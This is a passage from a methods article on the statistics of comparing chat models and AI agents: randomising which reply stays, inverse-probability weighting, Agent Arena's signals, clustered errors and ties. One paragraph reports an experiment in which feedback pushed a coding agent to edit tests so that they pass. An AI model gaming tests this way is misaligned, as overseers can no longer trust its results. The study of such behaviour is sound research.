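Analysts often correct uneven data by weighting. If one kind of observation is half as common as it should be, they count each one twice. This works for uneven match-ups on a leaderboard, because every pair of models meets at least sometimes, but not for a shared thread that always keeps the preferred reply. A user who prefers the speech has no chance of continuing from the question, so the data contain no such conversations to weight.

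Users who prefer the question do continue from it, but they may have different needs. Suppose 70% of users prefer the speech, and 60% of them end up with a text they use. The other 30% prefer the question, and 90% of them end up with a text they use. The question seems 30 points better. But to know which reply is better for everyone, we also need the figures in italics, which the study can't observe:

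| | Users who prefer the speech (70%) | Users who prefer the question (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continue from the speech | 60% | *50%* | 57% |
| All continue from the question, first possibility | *80%* | 90% | 83% |
| All continue from the question, second possibility | *40%* | 90% | 55% |

Both possibilities fit the observed results perfectly, so more votes wouldn't show which is true. In the first, the question is 26 points better than the speech, and in the second it is two points worse.

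The missing condition is positivity, which requires that each option have some chance of being chosen after every relevant history. Sawarni and colleagues list it as an assumption of their experiments on AI agents. Breaking ties at random, as in some of the crowdworker studies, provides positivity only for pairs of replies that the user considered equally good or equally bad.

### A known chance for either reply

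The remedy is to have the software choose at random which reply stays in the conversation after the user votes, instead of letting the vote alone decide. The researcher sets the probabilities in advance. They may depend on the conversation so far and on the vote, as long as each reply has a nonzero chance of staying.

To estimate how conversations would end if A's reply always stayed, the analyst takes the conversations in which it did and gives each one the weight

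W = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ),

where pₜ is the probability that the software would keep A's reply after turn t. If Y is the outcome of a conversation, the estimate is the weighted average ΣWY / ΣW. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. A conversation that had a one-in-ten chance of following its path counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar conversations that the draw sent elsewhere.

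With a fair coin and five continuations, each path has a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. A study of 3,200 conversations will have about 100 that follow A throughout and 100 that follow B throughout. The other 3,000 or so each follow one of 30 mixed paths.

If about half of conversations succeed, the success rate over 100 of them has a standard error of five points, and the difference between the two paths has a standard error of 7.1 points. Assigning each whole session to one model would instead give 1,600 sessions per model and a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference. Matching that with coin tosses would take 16 times as many conversations, or about 51,000. Each extra continuation halves the number of conversations on either path, so with ten continuations, only about three of the 3,200 would follow A throughout.

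Even those 100 conversations differ from conversations with A alone, because the user has also read B's replies and may tell A things that only B asked about.

Votes alone also can't show which model performs better when it continues from its own earlier replies. If the first five replies in a conversation came from A, the sixth vote compares A and B on A's history. The study needs a separate score for each reply, or an outcome for the whole conversation, such as whether the user kept the text.

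### The effect of one turn on the next

Estimating how one reply affects the next turn takes much less data. After the first vote, about 1,600 conversations continue from A's reply and 1,600 from B's, depending on the coin flip. If A wins 55% of the next votes in the first group and 50% in the second, the path effect is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8. The same conversations split again at every later turn, so each comparison uses all 3,200.

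Splitting the votes in an ordinary shared thread this way gives a biased answer, as the theory section explained. A coin toss removes that bias because both groups then get the same mix of requests and users, on average.

Effects that last longer take more conversations to measure. In about 800 of the 3,200 conversations, the last two replies will be A's, and in about 400 the last three will be. If earlier replies no longer matter, the analyst can estimate own-path performance from the last two and use 800 conversations per model instead of 100. That assumption suits models that recover quickly from mistakes, such as B in the theory section's reversal example, but not A.

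These methods come from medicine. In a sequentially randomised trial, doctors randomise the same patients more than once. They might randomly assign each patient to one of two drugs, then randomly assign those who don't improve to either a higher dose or a different drug. Such trials can compare whole treatment plans, such as "start with the first drug and switch if it fails", but only some of the patients will have followed any given plan.

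A micro-randomised trial randomises far more often, usually to measure a short-term effect. For example, a phone app could decide at random, five times a day, whether to suggest a walk, and then count the user's steps over the next half hour. Over six weeks, that gives 210 random decisions per person. Measuring how one chat reply affects the next turn is a similar problem, while measuring own-path performance is closer to evaluating a whole treatment plan.

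### What users lose

If a fair coin flip determines which reply stays in the conversation, users have to continue from the one they rejected half the time. Over five turns, only one conversation in 32 keeps the preferred reply every time. Losing the preferred reply may only annoy a crowdworker with an invented task, but someone who has to give a speech tomorrow loses work they need.

A gentler rule keeps the preferred reply 80% of the time, so about a third of five-turn conversations keep it at every turn. The loss of precision depends on what the study is estimating. Under this rule, a preferred reply that stays has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a rejected reply that stays has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Suppose A wins half of the votes. In a comparison at a single turn, 1,600 conversations on each side are then about as informative as 1,024 equally weighted ones. If the study instead looks at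 conversations that keep A's reply at all five turns, 100 of them are about as informative as 11. One in which A lost every vote has a weight of 3,125, compared with about 3 for one in which A won every vote, so a few unusual conversations can dominate the result.

Another option is to randomise which reply enters the conversation at one turn and keep the preferred reply at all the others. Half of users then always continue from the reply they preferred, and the rest continue once from a reply they didn't prefer. This design measures the effect of a single reply in conversations that otherwise follow the usual rule, which is useful for judging the bias of ordinary shared threads. It provides almost no evidence on own-path performance.

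The researcher can also exclude from the draw replies that would be harmful to continue from, such as dangerous medical advice. The software must identify these replies before the draw, and the study's results then don't apply to conversations that continue from them.

Some users will quit when they get the reply they rejected. Quitting is part of that reply's effect, so the analyst should count these users in the group they were randomly assigned to. Comparing only the users who stay would bring back the selection problem that randomisation removed. One solution is to use an outcome that every conversation has, such as whether the user got a finished text, and count quitting without one as a failure.

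### Agent Arena: one random model per session

Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026, randomises once, before the user writes anything. It ranks agents, language models that use tools such as web search and a command line to do a job. The user works with a single agent, so there is no second reply to reject.

For each session, the software draws a configuration at random. Arena's method can vary the tools, the instructions and other parts of the agent, but so far it varies only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to use. According to Arena (2026), users don't learn which model they had, even after giving feedback.

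Outcomes from the session replace pairwise votes. If Tᵢ is the model in session i and Yᵢ is the outcome, the estimated effect of model m is

τ̂(m) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions with Tᵢ = m) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions),

with wᵢ = q(Tᵢ) / pᵢ(Tᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the site drew that model for that session, and q is the model's probability in a fixed reference mix, usually one in which all models are equally likely. The estimator is called self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. The score of model m is its average outcome minus the average for the reference mix.

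Suppose the site draws a new model half of the time and two older ones a quarter of the time each, and their success rates are 70%, 60% and 50% respectively. The new model's larger share raises the plain average over all sessions to 62.5%. Weighting the new model's sessions by 2/3 and the others by 4/3 lowers the average to 60%, so the new model's effect is +10 points.

Because every score is relative to an average, adding a strong model lowers the other models' scores. It doesn't change the difference between two existing models' scores, which estimates E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], the estimand for randomised sessions. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so if a model's performance changes, its score changes too.

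Only one draw determines the path, so every session counts towards own-path performance. Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, and its first ranking had 18 entries. If the site had drawn these equally often, each would have had about 7,100 sessions that week. The difference between two models' success rates would then have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, if the outcome were recorded in every session and the rates were near 50%.

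The leaderboard has grown since. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only coding work, had 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models.

Arena calls the outcomes it measures "signals". It started with five and had four in its main index by mid-November, all with equal weight:

| Signal | Measure at launch | Measure after the changes |
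|---|---|---|
| Task Completion (at first "Confirmed Success") | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The same |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints about a task | The same |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | How well every turn that can be judged went, with repeated corrections counting more heavily |
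| Bash Reliability (at first "Bash Recovery") | How many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one | How often commands fail because of the agent's mistakes |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Not in the main index |

The choice of signals affects the ranking. In the *Coding Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 1,487 points to 1,380. But on Task Completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable, with 1,346 points to 1,338, so Fable's large overall lead comes mainly from the other signals.

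### Signals that depend on the user

Random assignment measures a model's total effect, including its effect on what users do, which a vote on two replies would not capture. If an agent's bad guess forces someone to write three corrections, those corrections and any resulting failure count against the model. Arena found, for example, that some models with lower list prices cost more per session, partly because users needed more turns before they were satisfied.

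This works only for outcomes that every session has. Steerability originally had a value only if the user corrected the agent, and the agent's quality affects how often that happens. The problem is easiest to see with two models that are equally good at fixing mistakes. Suppose each gets 500 easy and 500 hard jobs, and both fix 90% of mistakes on easy jobs and 50% on hard ones. The only difference is that model A makes fewer mistakes on easy jobs:

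| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who correct it on easy jobs | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Users who correct it on hard jobs | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Mistakes fixed after a correction | 170 of 300 (57%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Jobs that end well | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

On the original signal, B would win by 13 points, although A makes fewer mistakes and more of its jobs end well. Most of A's corrections concern hard jobs, because its users rarely need to correct it on easy ones. The software assigned the sessions at random, but the sessions with corrections are not a random sample of them. The signal can be distorted in the same way if demanding users correct small flaws that others ignore. It is still fair to compare the share of all sessions that had a correction, which was 30% for A and 50% for B.

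Arena fixed much of this on 30 September 2026. According to its changelog, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass under the old score, while one that was right the first time got no credit. The new score uses every turn that can be judged, so A would get the higher score in the example. Arena's guide to Agent Mode, dated 18 November, still defines Steerability by what happens after a correction. The changelog gives a date and a reason for the change, so it probably describes the current score more accurately.

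The old Bash signal had the same flaw, because it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. Since 12 October, Arena has measured failures per command, and a session without failures counts in the model's favour. But the model still affects the denominator, the number of commands run. An agent that runs ten trivial commands before each difficult one has a lower failure rate than an agent that runs only the difficult ones, even if both fail equally often on those.

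Other signals may depend on who responds. A satisfied user might download the finished file and leave without clicking anything, while a dissatisfied one clicks "disapprove". If tasks without a click don't count, the comparison includes only users who chose to click, and the model influences that choice too. Publishing the share of tasks with a click for each model would help readers judge how serious this problem is.

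The same model normally stays for the whole conversation, but Arena's software may replace it if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. To keep the comparison random, such a session has to count for the model that the software drew first. Counting it for the replacement, or excluding it, would remove some of the first model's worst sessions from its score. But counting it for the first model can credit that model with the replacement's work, so the score measures the result of starting with a model on Arena, which is not quite the same as the result of using that model alone.

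### Randomising inside a session

Agent Arena can show that sessions go better with one model than with another, but not which of the model's replies made the difference. Sawarni and colleagues instead randomise at each decision within a session, building on micro-randomised trials. Their experiments test whether it helps to have a stronger model review what an agent is about to do, rather than the effect of switching between models.

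In one experiment, an agent handled orders for simulated customers of an online shop. Each time it proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, a fair coin flip determined whether GPT-6 Luna would check the proposal first. Luna could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task.

The paper defines the effect of one review for a given rule π about later reviews:

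b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | history h].

Yₜ(1; π) is the final outcome if a review takes place now and rule π applies from then on, and Yₜ(0; π) is the outcome without a review now. The paper estimates three quantities, and each has a counterpart in a shared thread between models A and B:

| Quantity | In the agent experiments | In a shared thread |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with random continuation | Review this step or not, and toss a coin at later steps | Keep A's reply or B's now, and toss a coin at later turns |
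| Effect with no later intervention | Review this step or not, and review nothing later | Keep A's reply or B's now, and B's at every later turn |
| Policy gain | Review every step of one kind, compared with reviewing nothing | Keep A's replies throughout, compared with B's throughout |

The coin tosses identify the first quantity directly, without needing a correct model of how conversations develop. For the other two, data are again scarce because few sessions happen to follow the required path for long. The researchers therefore use a structural nested mean model, which adds assumptions about how the effect of a review varies with the history.

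In a chat, the method would work backwards from the last turn. If conversations succeed eight points more often when the last coin toss keeps A's reply, the analyst subtracts eight points from the outcomes of all conversations that kept it. This gives their average outcome had B's reply come last instead. The analyst then uses the adjusted outcomes to find the effect of the fourth toss when B's reply comes last, and repeats the process back to the first turn. If the effect at each turn is the same whatever came before, the five effects add up to the difference between using A throughout and using B throughout.

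This estimate uses all 3,200 conversations, which lowers its standard error from 7.1 points to about 4. But the simplest version assumes that A's fourth reply helps as much after three bad replies as after three good ones, and path dependence gives us reason to doubt that. The analyst can let the effect vary with the earlier replies, but this loses some of the added precision.

Sawarni and colleagues checked the method on nine rules for when to review, such as reviewing every request for order details. They estimated each rule's benefit from the same 2,280 randomised sessions, then measured it directly by running 456 new sessions under each rule. Both methods found a benefit for all nine rules, and for eight of them the direct measurement fell within the first estimate's 95% confidence interval. These results are encouraging, although the agent was a small model, GPT-5 nano, and the customers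 were simulated.

The effect of feedback may also depend on when it arrives. In a coding experiment, the researchers randomly gave an agent either neutral feedback or feedback encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful feedback raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The intervals overlap, so the increase from the first attempt to the fifth is uncertain. The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests already passed and 0.3 points when fewer than half did.

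An average path effect near zero in a chat could likewise hide a large effect at certain turns, such as those where one model asks a question and the other guesses. An analyst can look for such effects by grouping turns, as long as the groups depend only on what was known before the coin toss. But testing many groups will produce some false alarms. One of the paper's experiments has 49 overlapping groups, and its confidence intervals don't correct for that, so Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising results in a new trial.

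A chat study could also combine the two levels of randomisation. At the start of each session, the software could draw one model for the first two turns and, independently, one for the rest. With 3,200 sessions, about 800 would have A throughout, 800 would have B throughout, and 800 would switch in each direction. The difference in own-path performance would have a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 7.1 for five coin tosses. Comparing the sessions that A finishes would show how much it matters which model started them. Sessions that end before the switch would still have to count in their assigned groups. Arena's emergency replacements can't serve this purpose because they happen only in sessions that are already going wrong.

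## Counting votes from the same conversation

Randomisation can remove bias from a comparison, but the result may still look more certain than it is. If one person votes six times while planning Dana's party, the voter's taste, the task and the earlier replies affect all six votes. An analyst who treats the votes as independent will get error bars that are too narrow.

This false precision is separate from bias. Neither collecting more votes nor widening the error bars corrects a biased estimate. In the theory section's reversal example, A would still come out ahead in the shared thread, however carefully the analyst calculated the uncertainty.

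### What 600 votes are worth

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of votes per conversation, and ρ measures how similar votes from the same conversation are. ρ is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if the votes within each conversation always agree. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

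Suppose 100 conversations have six votes each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 600 votes carry about as much information as 300 independent votes. If model A wins 54.5% of them, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and A's lead looks statistically significant. The correct standard error is 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

For the same number of votes, more and shorter conversations give more information:

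| How the study collects 600 votes | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 conversations, 1 vote each | 600 | 600 |
| 300 conversations, 2 votes each | 571 | 500 |
| 100 conversations, 6 votes each | 480 | 300 |
| 20 conversations, 30 votes each | 245 | 88 |

The votes in one conversation never count as more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many there are, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is five, so the session with 118 votes in LMArena's data would count as fewer than five. Repeated ratings by an automated judge can count for even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one language model counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

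The formula assumes that all conversations have the same number of votes. If half of the 100 conversations have one vote and half have 11, the average is still six, but the long conversations supply 550 of the 600 votes. The analyst must then replace m with Σm²/Σm, which is 10.2, and the 600 votes are equivalent to only about 212 independent votes.

A small pilot can help researchers choose between more conversations and longer ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on maths problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. Pilot data from other questions predicted a ratio of 3.49 between the two, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 trials, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

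A positive ρ is not evidence of path dependence, because someone who likes A's tone may vote for A every time, even if the earlier replies have no effect on the later ones.

### Resampling whole conversations

An analyst can also estimate the uncertainty directly from the votes, without choosing a value for ρ. One way is a clustered standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests with groups of related questions. For a win rate based on n votes, it is

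SE = (1/n) √( Σ over conversations of [Σ (y − ȳ)]² ).

Here y is 1 if A won the vote and 0 if it lost, and ȳ is A's overall win rate. The formula adds up the deviations from ȳ within each conversation before squaring them. If votes in the same conversation tend to go the same way, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows.

The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller applied it to Anthropic models' results on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H.

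The other way is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For Bradley–Terry scores, it works like this:

1. Draw conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the votes from each conversation, and repeat them if the conversation appears more than once.
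3. Refit the Bradley–Terry model and record the differences between the models' scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences for a pair of models is its confidence interval.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this method on research proposals. Four models each wrote a proposal on 200 topics, and an automated judge compared all six pairs on each topic. Resampling whole topics gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs, but the models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples. The gaps between those models were large, and wider intervals matter more at the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps are small.

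If each person contributes several conversations, the analyst should resample people and keep each person's conversations together. Published data often make this impossible. Outsiders can resample sessions in LMArena's data, but not people. LMArena lets people vote as often as they like, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the data don't show which votes came from the same person.

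Data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, have the same gap. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) kept only one vote per conversation, but could not check whether one person's conversations resembled each other. Their main findings were similar when they resampled whole weeks, though they note that this can't replace resampling users.

These methods also need enough conversations or people. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe a formula for Bradley–Terry scores that clusters votes by judge and works only if there are more judges than scores to estimate. In their example with five AI agents, Kovuru and Jannu would publish no interval if three people had cast all 211 votes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual clustered intervals can fail on small data sets and offers a Bayesian model as an alternative. That warning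 applies to the small crowdworker study by Liu and colleagues.

### How often the correction changes a finding

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured how many findings disappear when the analysis accounts for dependence between turns. It used 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and chat models, with 11,639 turn pairs, each a message and its reply. The study tested whether measures of the text, such as how far its meaning moved from one turn to the next, were correlated with labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. It did not compare models.

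Of 113 such tests, 65 found a significant correlation when every turn was treated as independent. After a correction that included resampling whole conversations, 30 of those 65 (46.2%) were no longer significant. One measure had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across 11,395 turn pairs, which would be overwhelming evidence if the pairs were independent, but resampling conversations gave a p-value of 0.059. Much of the variation in both the measure and the label was between conversations, so thousands of turns provided far less evidence than the same number of independent turns would have.

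In simulations with no real correlation, the uncorrected test gave false positives up to 70.6% of the time, compared with about 5% to 6% when Schessl resampled conversations. Findings that passed the corrected test also replicated more often in new conversations (10 of 35) than those that passed only the uncorrected test (2 of 21). However, the corrected test misses some real effects, so a finding that fails it may still be true.

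The same procedure changed almost nothing on three public collections of conversations between people. A fourth, AnnoMI, gave a result in between:

| Conversations | Number | What the labels mark | Significant before correction | No longer significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schessl's chats with AI models | 202 | Manipulation and two other behaviours | 65 | 30 (46.2%) |
| DailyDialog, everyday dialogues | 2,000 | Emotion, questions | 23 | 0 |
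| MELD, short dialogues | 1,015 | Negative sentiment | 11 | 0 |
| Switchboard, phone calls | 1,150 | Questions, brief acknowledgements | 19 | 1 (5.3%) |
| AnnoMI, counselling demonstrations | 133 | Talk of change, reflections | 21 | 4 (19.0%) |

Dependence inflates significance most when both the measure and the label persist from turn to turn. Manipulation tended to persist in Schessl's chats. The labels in the first three public collections showed no such persistence, and a question often made another question less likely. Those collections also had at least a thousand conversations each, while one person supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs in Schessl's data, so the 46.2% is not a general failure rate.

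A finding can remain significant even if its original error bars were wrong. In AnnoMI, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.7, but most findings remained significant.

Votes probably depend on each other most when the same two models answer throughout a thread, because the user's taste favors the same model in every vote. Arena draws a new pair after each vote, so a preference for one model has fewer chances to affect several votes in a session. A preference for a certain style can still make the votes correlated.

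### Long conversations and short ones

The analyst also has to decide how much each conversation counts. Suppose 80 short conversations have two votes each and A wins 70% of those votes, while 20 long conversations have 12 votes each and A wins 40%. A wins 208 of the 400 votes, or 52%. If the analyst instead averages A's win rates across the 100 conversations, the result is 64%.

The first figure describes the average vote, so long conversations influence it more, while the second describes the average conversation. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment. In its invented example, a treatment has an effect of 5 in three small hospitals and 1 in three large ones. The effect averages 1.4 across patients and 3 across hospitals.

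To give every conversation equal weight in a Bradley–Terry fit, the analyst can weight each vote by 1/m, where m is the number of votes in its conversation. Resampling without these weights would widen the interval around the 52% but would not change the estimate to 64%.

Many analysts handle related observations with a mixed-effects model, which gives each group its own baseline. Kahan and colleagues warn that this model weights groups by their size and the correlation within them. If results differ between large and small groups, the model may not correctly estimate either the average across observations or the average across groups, even with a large sample.

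When each model has its own conversations, weighting by turns also lets a model's replies affect how much each conversation counts toward its score. Suppose half of A's conversations end after one good reply, while misunderstandings stretch the other half to six replies, three of them good. Then 57% of A's replies are good, but its average conversation scores 75%. The lower figure reflects how much of the users' time the misunderstandings took up, while the higher one shows how A does in a typical conversation.

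### Counting who won most turns

Crediting each conversation to the model that won most of its turns can widen a lead by arithmetic alone. If A has a 60% chance of winning each of five independent turns, its chance of winning at least three is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If a model wins each turn with 60% probability and the votes are independent, it wins the majority vote in about 68% of five-turn conversations. With 101 turns, it would win about 98%. If all the votes in each conversation went the same way, it would win 60% regardless of length. A majority score therefore depends on the length of the conversations and the correlation between votes, as well as on the models.

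Counting majorities can give a larger margin but weaker evidence. With 100 conversations of five independent turns, the per-turn lead is 10 points with a standard error of 2.2, or 4.6 standard errors. The majority lead is 18 points with a standard error of 4.7, or 3.9 standard errors. Counting majorities discards information because it treats a 3–2 result the same as a 5–0 result.

In the study by Smith and colleagues, if turns had been independent, majority counting would have raised the full BlenderBot's share against the Reddit model from 82% to about 96%. Majority counting alone could therefore explain most or all of the rise to 93%. It produces one result per conversation, so votes within a conversation no longer need a correction. But the average win rate per conversation has the same advantage and keeps the size of each win.

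### First turns, and win rates by turn

Kirk and colleagues used only first-turn votes for their PRISM ranking. This removes path dependence, and it also removes the correlation between votes within a conversation because each conversation supplies only one first-turn vote.

On live sites, the analyst has to select these votes by the number of messages before them, not by their order in the session. In the Compar:IA data, 11.3% of the votes analysed came after more than one user message.

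*UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversations of up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, but GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth. The four leading agents appeared in six different orders as the number of allowed turns rose from one to eight. They finished close together, with between 76.4% and 81.9% of tasks solved, so small differences could produce some of these changes. Even so, a first-turn ranking would have put the wrong agent first for someone willing to use eight turns on a task.

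To keep the later votes, the analyst can let each model's strength change with the turn number t:

P(A beats B at turn t) = σ(βA − βB + (γA − γB)(t − 1)).

The β terms are the models' strengths on the first turn, and the γ terms are how much those strengths change per turn. If A starts 0.4 ahead and loses 0.1 per turn relative to B, it wins 60% of votes on the first turn and 50% on the fifth. A pooled score would fall in between, depending on how many people kept chatting. A straight-line trend can miss a sudden change after the greeting, so a study with enough votes should estimate each turn separately.

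Zilinskas and colleagues used a similar approach to study formatting. When people voted after one message, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text had 30.1% higher odds of winning. When they voted after several messages, its odds were 7.4% higher. A leaderboard that applies the same style correction at every turn could therefore correct too little for opening votes and too much for later ones. But users chose whether to continue, so the researchers don't claim that longer conversations made people care less about formatting.

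The same problem affects any trend in win rates. An analyst can reduce it by comparing first and fourth votes only in conversations that reached the fourth turn. Both sets of votes then come from the same people, although the first replies may have influenced who stayed. The task also changes between the first turn and the fourth, so the trend still doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation history.

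### Ties

A Bradley–Terry fit usually counts a tie as half a win for each model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two alternatives that give ties their own probability. Both assume that ties become more likely as the models' scores get closer.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found little support for that assumption. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in its three sets of Arena data were draws. The gap between the two models' ratings barely predicted whether a battle would end in a draw. Draws were 37% more likely than average for the requests that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated most objective. For example, two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie even if one is much stronger.

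They then tested four rating systems that update scores after every battle. Ignoring draws when updating the scores improved predictions of later battles, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help. The gains are small, but they suggest that a draw is often weak evidence that two models are equally good.

In a multi-turn comparison, ties can create a false trend. Suppose A wins 60% of the decisive votes on every turn, but half of the votes are ties on the first turn and only a fifth are on the fourth. If ties count as half a win, A scores 55% on the first turn and 58% on the fourth. Its lead seems to grow, although only the share of ties has changed. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately for each turn would reveal this.

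Dropping the ties avoids this false trend but doesn't undo their effect on the conversation. Under Arena's 2025 rule and Showdown's, a tie determines which replies stay, so it affects later votes even if the analyst ignores it. Since ties are more common on easy requests, votes that follow a tie may also involve easier tasks than votes that follow a clear win. To separate these effects, researchers need to choose at random which reply stays, and record that choice and every tie.
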